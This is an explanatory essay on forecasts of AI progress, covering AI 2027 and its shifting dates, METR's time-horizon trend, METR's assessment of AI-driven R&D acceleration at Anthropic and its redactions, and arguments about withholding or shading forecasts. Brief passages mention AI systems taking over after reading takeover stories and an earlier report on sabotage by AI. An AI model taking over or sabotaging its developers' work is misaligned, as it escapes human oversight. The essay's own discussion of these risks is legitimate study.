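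The critic SE Gyges thinks the shakiest assumptions in *AI 2027* are the ones that would be worth the most to OpenAI if true. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a defender quotes the footnote and points out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety. Gyges answers that someone who leaves a company over one disagreement probably still shares most of its other views. This may explain why a warning can resemble material written for investors, but it is not evidence that anyone used the warning to attract investment.

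AI systems may also read forecasts about AI, because developers train them on text from the internet. Sun asked whether systems that had read *AI 2027* might come to believe that AIs take over. Kokotajlo replied that a company whose AI might take over because of a story it had read was already building it wrongly. If you find raccoons living in the machinery of your moon rocket, he said, you should remove them, but you still shouldn't get on the rocket. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, had itself remarked that themes from science fiction seem to appear in the behaviour of real AI systems.

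### The year in the title

The authors all thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but they put the year by which arrival was as likely as not (the median) later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because a technology can arrive decades late but only a few years early.

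Kokotajlo and colleagues disclosed this in their first footnote. Alexander (2025) was more candid in *Introducing AI 2027*, explaining that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that they kept the earlier year partly because it would have been annoying to change. He suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. If that is the whole explanation, they did not shade the forecast for effect. But most people who hear of a forecast never see its footnotes. Douthat's New York Times interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (May 2025), appeared under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

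A detailed story can also suggest more confidence than its authors have. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of events unfolding exactly as in the story was extremely small. Eli Lifland, another author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had given perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goal the story's AI ends up with.

The forecast got a lot of publicity for a document with five technical appendices. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo leads, reports in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI.

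The authors have revised their dates in both directions since then. The table gives their median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, a stricter standard than some definitions of AGI. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
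|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, several newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of humanity. The team complained that journalists had compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one, which added about a year to the apparent delay. In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts earlier because AI's programming ability had improved faster than expected, and it moved them slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then it judged that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario.

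For that update they added a simpler method. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assume that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. He thought a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI once uplift reached 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

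$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings, or about 21 months.}$$

That puts the milestone in the first half of 2028. The forecasters base their estimates on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who they think probably exaggerate, and on the opinions of researchers they respect. Lifland thinks his median fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues at RAND worry about this kind of influence.

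The forecasters also changed what their dates mean. They had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody intervened. Their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a ban would no longer prove them wrong. But journalists who overlooked a footnote about medians may overlook this condition too.

### METR's trend line

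In March 2025 METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. They timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in programming, that took anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. Then they gave the tasks to AI models released since 2019. For each model they fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

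Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time ($p = 1/2$). The best model then available had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

If the trend continues, going from 50 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours, a 200-fold increase, would take 7.6 doublings. That is about four and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, but only two and a half years if each takes four. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the doubling time had fallen to four months.

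Kwa and colleagues measured the length of tasks AI can complete, so their paper is harder to dismiss as speculation than a story is. It also had a traceable effect on other forecasts. Kokotajlo's team extended the paper's trend to build one of their two models for *AI 2027*, and in April 2026 they called the trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate programming. They have since given it less weight. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, and small disagreements about whether the trend is accelerating lead to very different dates.

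### Do short timelines bring money or caution?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the AI safety community spends far too much time on timelines. In her view, the danger has for years been close enough to act on, and a campaign for a pause makes sense whether AGI is three years away or ten. She has watched people abandon good projects that would have produced results in 2029 for worse ones they could finish sooner. She also thinks that dates frighten newcomers and lead them to quibble with the forecast when they could be calling their representatives.

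A commenter took the complaint further, arguing that if you convince an investor that AGI is near but not that it is dangerous, his first reaction will be to rush money into the race, and AGI will come sooner.

West, who works at METR and was the corresponding author of its time-horizon paper, replied that he had worried about this before publication but did not feel that it had happened. In his experience, almost everyone who sincerely believes that AGI is close is scared by it. Investors who say they believe it usually mean that AI companies will multiply their revenue a hundredfold in five years, and do not imagine a company that could impose a global dictatorship. These investors tend to back small companies that build products on other firms' models, because most venture capital funds are too small to invest in the leading laboratories. West thought these investments could still speed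 up AI somewhat. When the paper came out, he also noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

West pointed out some limits himself. The people who contact him are not a random sample, and anyone can buy shares in a public company. A very large investor such as Masayoshi Son of SoftBank probably thinks he has better information than METR can publish. The share price is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia was worth almost $3 trillion in March 2025 and a rise of 1 per cent, too small to stand out from ordinary daily movements, would have added nearly $30 billion. The share price also would not reveal an effect that built up over months as other forecasters adopted the trend.

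Investors react to AI products. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value on a single day in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term interest rates fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means that investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, less likely. Neither change suggests that the releases convinced investors that AGI was imminent. A similar study of the days when famous timelines appeared would bear more directly on West's claim, because it would measure reactions to forecasts rather than to released models.

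Other people in the discussion defended timelines as a way to reach governments. Most officials do not follow AI closely, and a forecast backed by evidence can persuade them to look at a risk that would otherwise compete with hundreds of others for their attention. A date may also help people who vaguely assume AI is inevitable think about what they could do before it arrives.

### Epoch and Mechanize

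Critics found a more concrete grievance in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the research group Epoch AI, left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch AI publishes data on trends in AI, and many people concerned about AI risk relied on its work. The three planned to build simulated workplaces in which developers could train AI, and told prospective backers that workers worldwide earn more than $60 trillion a year.

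Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation that built the *AI 2027* website, complained that this seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been contributing to efforts to make AI more capable. Besiroglu told critics that automation would make people much richer, according to TechCrunch. The founders later argued in an essay, *The future of AI is already written*, that full automation is inevitable and that people can choose only whether to hasten it.

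The complaint is partly right. The founders had learned where the profitable gaps were by studying AI trends for several years, partly with money from donors who wanted to reduce risk. But short timelines can't explain the decision, because Erdil and Besiroglu said in an interview released the same week that AGI was probably decades away. They wanted it sooner, while Kokotajlo expected it within a few years and wanted it later. Their opinions of the technology explain their actions better than their predicted dates do.

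### Forecasts as a reason to slow down

Kokotajlo hoped that readers would try to slow AI development. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans subject to Chinese AI.

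Some readers said this answer showed that *AI 2027* had completely failed to make a pause thinkable, since Vance immediately turned to the race with China. Others were amazed that something written by a small non-profit had led a vice president to discuss a pause at all. American officials had treated China as a technological rival for more than a decade, so Vance could have held that view without reading *AI 2027*. The interview shows that the forecast reached him and got him talking about loss of control, but not that he changed any policy.

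Campaigners have since made the expected date part of their case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on technological risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Bengio had also recommended *AI 2027*. The statement opens with leading companies' goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. The companies had announced that goal partly to attract money and staff, and the campaigners cited it as a reason to stop them.

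In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

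Casar's narrower ban targets the mechanism that drives the story in *AI 2027*, which suggests that the scenario may have influenced the bill. But Yudkowsky and others had described an intelligence explosion many years earlier, and by 2026 legislators could point to the behaviour of real AI systems as well as to predictions. Crediting Kokotajlo with the bill should require a dated document if blaming Aschenbrenner for the commission's proposal does.

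Some of the companies' own leaders have also argued for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in an essay in September 2026. Anthropic had warned investors in 2023 that competitors might soon be unable to catch up with the leaders, so it has now used forecasts of rapid progress to argue both for moving fast and for slowing down. Amodei's essay came before METR's finding, published in November, that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, the Associated Press reported.

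Kokotajlo had predicted that some companies that had fallen behind would start calling for regulation to hold back the leader. That explanation fits Anthropic badly, since its models were among the best available. A leader can also have a selfish reason, because a general slowdown would help it keep its position. But asking for a waiver also makes sense for a sincere company, since one that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.

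Calling for restraint carried a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. That claim does not apply to a chief executive who predicts danger but speeds up development.

People who use early dates to argue for caution also risk their credibility if the dates pass. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because AI had not taken off rapidly and several companies were still competing closely. "AI 2027", the scenario critics most often had in mind, put the takeoff in 2027, and Kokotajlo's median that month was the end of 2029. Sacks was judging the forecast well before its date, but the title made this easier by including the year its authors thought most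 likely.

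## Withheld forecasts and redacted evidence on the pace of AI, 2018 to 2026

Sacks could criticise Kokotajlo's forecast because Kokotajlo had published both his dates and his reasons. Other people who expected rapid progress have withheld their dates or their reasons, often because they feared that publishing them would speed up AI. They may have been right to worry, but outsiders then have to decide whether to believe a forecast they cannot check. The best-documented case is from November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

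### Research kept private by default

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares (2018), who ran the institute, called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research. His post explaining the policy also invited engineers to apply for jobs on projects whose technical details he would not describe.

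The institute was trying to find clearer concepts for thinking about AI and its goals, and Soares could not predict whether these would also help people build more powerful systems. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and the institute would want to spread ideas like that as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that recognise cats in photographs, though it cannot do this by itself. If the institute's ideas resembled probability theory, other people might use them to build AI sooner, and it could take five or ten years for anyone to see how.

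Soares also had reasons for the policy that did not depend on this danger being real. Researchers had told him that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be repeated outside. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished work. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, attract donors and get criticism from other scientists, and he called these drawbacks substantial.

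The policy covered research results, not forecasts. Soares wrote that many of his colleagues were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress", but he gave no date and said people at the institute disagreed significantly about timelines. Expecting AGI soon was, at least in this case, a reason to publish more, since Soares pointed out that his main argument for secrecy is weaker if a new theory would have little time to influence how people build AGI.

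The institute announced at the end of 2020 that this research had gone more slowly than hoped and that it was winding down most of the work. Because the institute had published so little, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas had been dangerous or had not worked.

Anthropic adopted a similar policy for research on making models more capable. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said that it generally did not publish this work because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also chosen not to release the first version of its model Claude in 2022. But it did share its expectations with prospective investors, telling them in 2023 that the leading companies might soon be too far ahead to catch.

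### Cotra's draft

Ajeya Cotra gave different reasons for her request to readers in 2020, although it looks like another attempt to keep a forecast quiet. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had begun funding Esvelt's research on biological risks in 2019. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. She also estimated when a developer could afford that much computing.

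In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) gave readers of an online forum her full report and a working computer model, and asked for criticism. She asked them not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view, many of the numbers were still changing, and there might be errors. She did not mention any risk of speeding up AI, so her request is not evidence that she considered the forecast an attention hazard.

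Cotra's draft shows that someone can limit the attention a forecast gets without hiding the reasoning. People share a chart with a date on it much more widely than the pages of caveats behind it, as Kokotajlo's team found with the year in their title. Cotra tried to limit how widely her chart spread while letting anyone check the calculation. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to the draft, including some long critiques, and in 2022 she publicly moved her estimate from about 2050 to about 2040.

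### Taylor's objection to secret reasons

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that secrecy and short timelines were a suspicious combination. She described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years. It said many of its reasons were secret because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. A colleague she told about this admired it as "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

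Taylor argued that each of these claims protects the others. If AGI is close, the organisation's work is urgent and deserves money. If the reasons for believing AGI is close are dangerous, the organisation has to discuss them in private, so outsiders cannot find out whether it is. Meanwhile, the people making the claims receive the funding and decide who may join the discussion. She compared this with the American alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project. She did not think everyone involved was consciously lying, but she thought the incentives would distort forecasts even if everyone were sincere.

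Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, objected that it was unfair to call sincere but biased reasoning a scam. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines. Most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits and had no product to sell, though another participant answered that non-profits also gain influence by announcing new dangers. Others pointed out that several of the most prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, were then telling the public that AGI was far away. These researchers also had a motive, because many people in the field feared losing funding when the excitement collapsed.

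The reply most relevant to attention hazards was that the people with the strongest evidence may stay silent. Suppose Alice thinks terrorists could make a biological weapon fairly easily, and a sceptic publishes an essay arguing that they couldn't. Alice can refute the essay only by explaining how to make the weapon, so she says nothing and the sceptic appears to have won. If people with the strongest evidence for short timelines behave like Alice, the public debate will make AGI look further away than it is. This doesn't refute Taylor, because secrecy can protect a false forecast from criticism as well as prevent people from establishing a true one, and an outsider can't tell from the silence which has happened.

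Participants suggested two ways around the problem. A forecaster could publish her probabilities and say roughly how much of her reasoning rested on evidence she would not share. Or the two sides could find someone they both trusted to look at the evidence and report back.

AI has since advanced much faster than most sceptics expected in 2019. One participant wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about its practical effects. But Taylor had complained that nobody could check the secret reasons, and later progress does not show that those reasons were sound. An organisation could have been right about the date because of public trends, such as cheaper computing.

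### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR and Anthropic tried something close to both suggestions at once. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, in which it tried to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, while Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking the industry to slow down.

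METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included test scores for unreleased models, about fifteen interviews with important staff, and figures on training, computing, spending on AI agents, and how much code the company and some of its research teams wrote. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and it could redact anything non-public from METR's report. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

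The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

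Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because METR had doubts about the index itself. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

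The uncertainty matters a great deal for anyone trying to predict what happens next. Suppose that the causes simply add up, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase over the old rate:

| Current rate (old rate = 1) | Increase due to AI | Rate without that increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

METR's range includes both the first row and the last. In the first, AI adds about 25% to the old pace, which a company might get from hiring well. In the last, it adds more than 150%, and each new model could considerably speed up work on the next.

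In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into them and because a faster programmer does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The evidence from unreleased models mattered more. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one sudden jump. An outsider who doubted the acceleration in October was therefore being reasonable, given the evidence available.

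### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of its analysis of what might stop the acceleration. METR could still say that it had seen no sign of a serious obstacle in computing, data or research methods in the next twelve months. It added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, but readers could not examine what had changed it.

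In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive, and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

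McCandlish had experience with roadmaps, having played a leading part in writing OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. DeepMind's researchers could correct that paper's mistaken advice on model size because OpenAI had published its method. If METR or Anthropic has misread the redacted evidence, no outside researcher is in a position to find the mistake.

METR similarly complained that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it needs their permission to do this kind of work again.

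Anthropic also had a financial reason to withhold material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company planned to go public later that month, in what might be the largest share offering ever. If competitors copied a method that doubles the speed of AI research, it would be dangerous and would also be worth less to Anthropic's shareholders. Concern for safety and concern for the share price would therefore lead Anthropic to delete many of the same pages, and nobody outside the company can tell which concern decided the matter. Only concern for the share price would be a reason to delete a finding that embarrassed Anthropic but was of no use to its rivals, and only someone who has read the full text can say whether it contained any such finding.

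METR has sometimes been able to vouch for redactions. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions in an earlier report on sabotage by AI justified them on balance. It has been less satisfied with Anthropic's own accounts of AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited was too small and badly framed. In November, METR found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration then under way.

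That last finding complicates Taylor's criticism that organisations would use secrecy to make AGI look closer than it was. Here a company with secret evidence had published a report that made progress look slower than its own data suggested. METR's finding doesn't establish why. The company may have been cautious, or the data may have changed while it was writing the August report. But an outsider who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their speed would have corrected in the wrong direction.

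### What rivals could still learn

The redactions probably reduce an idea hazard. A competitor who learned which part of Anthropic's research AI had sped up most could concentrate on the same part, even without seeing any of Anthropic's code. The redactions do much less to reduce the attention hazard. Every competitor can still learn from the published conclusions that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, that AI is probably the main reason, that faster growth in training computing is not, and that people working with AI assistants achieved most of the speedup without fully autonomous systems. A manager who doubted whether such tools were worth the money now has a good reason to buy more of them, and a government already worried about falling behind has a number to quote.

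The redactions may also keep more from the public than from Anthropic's closest competitors. OpenAI and Google can compare METR's headline figure with their own unreleased models and usage data to guess at what is missing. Legislators and academics have nothing comparable. The developers held back by the redactions are the smaller or less advanced ones, which might gain most from a roadmap.

Readers may learn something even from what is withheld. In 1942 Flerov inferred from the absence of American papers on fission that the research had become secret, and METR said that it was hard to describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Rivals can also infer too much from missing information. One participant in the 2019 debate gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which American officials justified by savings that were plainly unrealistic. Soviet planners assumed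 that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they discovered what that was.

### How forecasters reacted

Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines. He noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz estimated that progress was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

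He changed his own forecast only slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, and he thought people should have believed that the companies' private information supported this. But that is easier to say after METR has looked at the information. The companies were raising money when they made these claims, and Taylor had given reasons to discount such statements.

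METR's report is also only partly independent confirmation. METR interpreted the evidence independently, but Anthropic supplied the data, designed the index and chose what readers could see. The strongest reason to trust METR's conclusion is that METR disagreed with Anthropic when it had grounds to. It rejected the employees' twelvefold estimate as too weak to use and criticised the August report for understating the pace.

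Some people reacted to little more than the headline. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, has a foreword by Patrick Wood, an editor who publishes his own estimate of how quickly AI's abilities double. Wood noted that METR used the word "acceleration" 153 times, and shortened his estimate from 3.1 months to 3.0.

These are all changes of opinion. Any evidence that a rival laboratory moved money or researchers because of METR's figure would be in its internal budgets, which outsiders have not seen.

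### Anthropic's own threshold

METR's conclusions were also relevant to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve and includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who by then worked at METR, said that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold.

In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish did not say whether he agreed. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood relative to the policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

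Such an analysis would draw on the same internal data that METR saw, so agreement between the two would be only weak confirmation. Investors have one protection that Taylor's readers lacked in 2019, which is that American law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a share prospectus. But the law also encourages companies to mention every danger they can foresee, since investors find it hard to sue over a risk the prospectus described.

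## Whether experts should say what they expect

Most experts can say what they like about the future, whereas investors can sue a company over a misleading forecast in its prospectus. If an expert privately thinks that a dangerous technology will arrive much sooner than the public assumes, she can publish that forecast, publish a deliberately distorted one, say nothing, or tell a few people she trusts. Any of these can be a sincere attempt to prevent harm, even the distorted forecast. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" would be an example if he meant it to delay a weapon.

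### The argument for keeping quiet

An expert who wants to do as little harm as possible might start by comparing expected values. Suppose she thinks publishing her forecast has a 5% chance of starting a race that would shorten the world's preparation time by two years, and a 50% chance of getting governments to start preparing three months earlier. The expected loss is 1.2 months and the expected gain is 1.5, so she should publish. If the chance of a race is 10%, the expected loss is 2.4 months and she should keep quiet. But nobody can tell 5% from 10% in a case like this. Historians still disagree about the effects of forecasts from the 1930s, even though they can read the letters of the people involved.

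An expert might decide that wrongly staying silent is safer than wrongly publishing, because she can publish later but can't withdraw a forecast that people have read. That is a good reason for withholding a weapon design, but a warning loses value while she waits, because the people who need to prepare have less time.

A better argument for holding back concerns the other people who could publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each judges the step as best she can, and each may be wrong. If ten experts each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

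$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

With twenty experts it is 88%. The most optimistic member makes the decision for everyone, even though nobody in this example is reckless and the group's average judgement may be excellent. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Every government that knew its mechanism had decided to keep it secret, but the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

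Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests. An expert should ask what it would mean if no one else wanted to publish, since her decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the benefit looks positive, but each member of a group of four should wait until it looks one standard deviation above zero. The experts can also vote or, if they can't talk to each other, each imagine how the vote would go. A whole field can also agree to pause, as American biologists did in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February had settled on guidelines.

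Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, but most people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to remember leaks that turned out well, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. They also concede that where other pressures already keep people too quiet, the curse may bring disclosure closer to the right level.

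The 65% figure holds only if the ten experts make independent mistakes, but AI forecasters read each other's work and go to the same conferences. If all ten relied on the same argument when deciding whether to publish a forecast, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would fall to 10%. The same calculation also applies to wrongly staying silent. If ten experts draft a joint warning that would do good, any of them can block it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the warning fails 65% of the time.

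Publishing a forecast also differs from revealing the secret of the hydrogen bomb because its effect is usually a matter of degree. Readers have already seen dozens of predicted dates for AGI, so one more from an unknown forecaster draws very little additional attention. If nine out of ten experts keep quiet out of caution, the public hears only from the one who is least worried about the consequences of speaking.

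### The argument for saying it

Governments need years to write laws, train inspectors and build up medical stockpiles, and they can't act on a forecast they haven't heard. Leading AI companies usually know more than any outside forecaster because they test their models before releasing them. Legislators and universities can therefore learn a good deal from a candid public forecast that would add little to what those companies know. The forecast could still lead to a new competitor, probably by attracting an investor or a government that had not been paying attention.

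Publishing a forecast also exposes mistakes. Hardly anyone could correct the Allied physicists who overestimated the German bomb project, because both sides worked in secret. An expert who privately gives a minister the wrong date for a technology's arrival can do as much damage as one who publishes it, and it may take much longer for someone to point out the error.

Candour also helps keep later warnings credible. If an expert admits in 2030 that she had added ten years to her public forecast for the public good, readers will wonder what else she adjusted, and probably whether her colleagues did the same. An expert who openly declines to give a date keeps more of her credibility because, although she has withheld information, readers don't have to reinterpret what she did say.

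### What happens when the audience knows the motive

Shading can do harm even when the audience can see through it, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. They studied cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that carry no penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. In their model, the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants and is never fooled on average, but he still learns less than the speaker could have told him.

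In an invented example, a minister knows that a technology will arrive between the start of 2030 and the start of 2060, and considers every date in that range equally likely. An expert knows the true date. The minister wants to plan for that date, but the expert fears attention to the technology and wants him to plan for a date three years later. The minister knows that she prefers the later date.

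If he took her word for it, she would add three years to the true date. He would expect that and subtract three, so she would have a reason to add six, and so on, until he could learn nothing from an exact date. She can still credibly tell him whether the technology will arrive before or after the start of 2039. If she says "before", he plans for the middle of that period, 2034.5, and if she says "after", he plans for 2049.5. If the true date were exactly 2039, she would want him to plan for 2042, which is halfway between his two plans, so either message would suit her equally. She prefers to say "before" for any earlier date and "after" for any later one, so she always sends the true message.

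| What the expert does | Minister's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Gives the exact date, and he can trust it | none |
| Wants him to plan three years late, and he knows it | 5.3 years |
| Says nothing | 8.7 years |

A bias of three years thus makes the minister's estimate more than five years less accurate. If the expert wanted to shift his plans by seven and a half years or more, she could tell him nothing useful. The expert loses too, because on average she doesn't delay his plans at all and she leaves him badly informed. She would have done better to commit in advance to telling the truth, if she could. Vague words are a familiar version of her two messages. Fermi called a ten per cent chance "remote" and Rabi did not, so a listener would have learned very little from the word alone.

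Real audiences are worse off than this minister because they often don't know which way the speaker leans. Company leaders gain from attention when they are raising money or recruiting. A worried researcher may fear the same attention and prefer to give a later date, or may want regulation and prefer an earlier one. Sarma and colleagues point out that most evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have an incentive to emphasise the speed-up. Readers who apply the same correction to every forecast, whether for hype or for caution, will therefore misjudge some speakers.

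Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001, in a model like Crawford and Sobel's, that a decision-maker always gains from consulting two experts biased in opposite directions, and never gains from adding a second expert biased in the same direction as the first. On this view, a legislator would learn more from one company leader and one campaigner than from five of either, provided she has identified their motives correctly.

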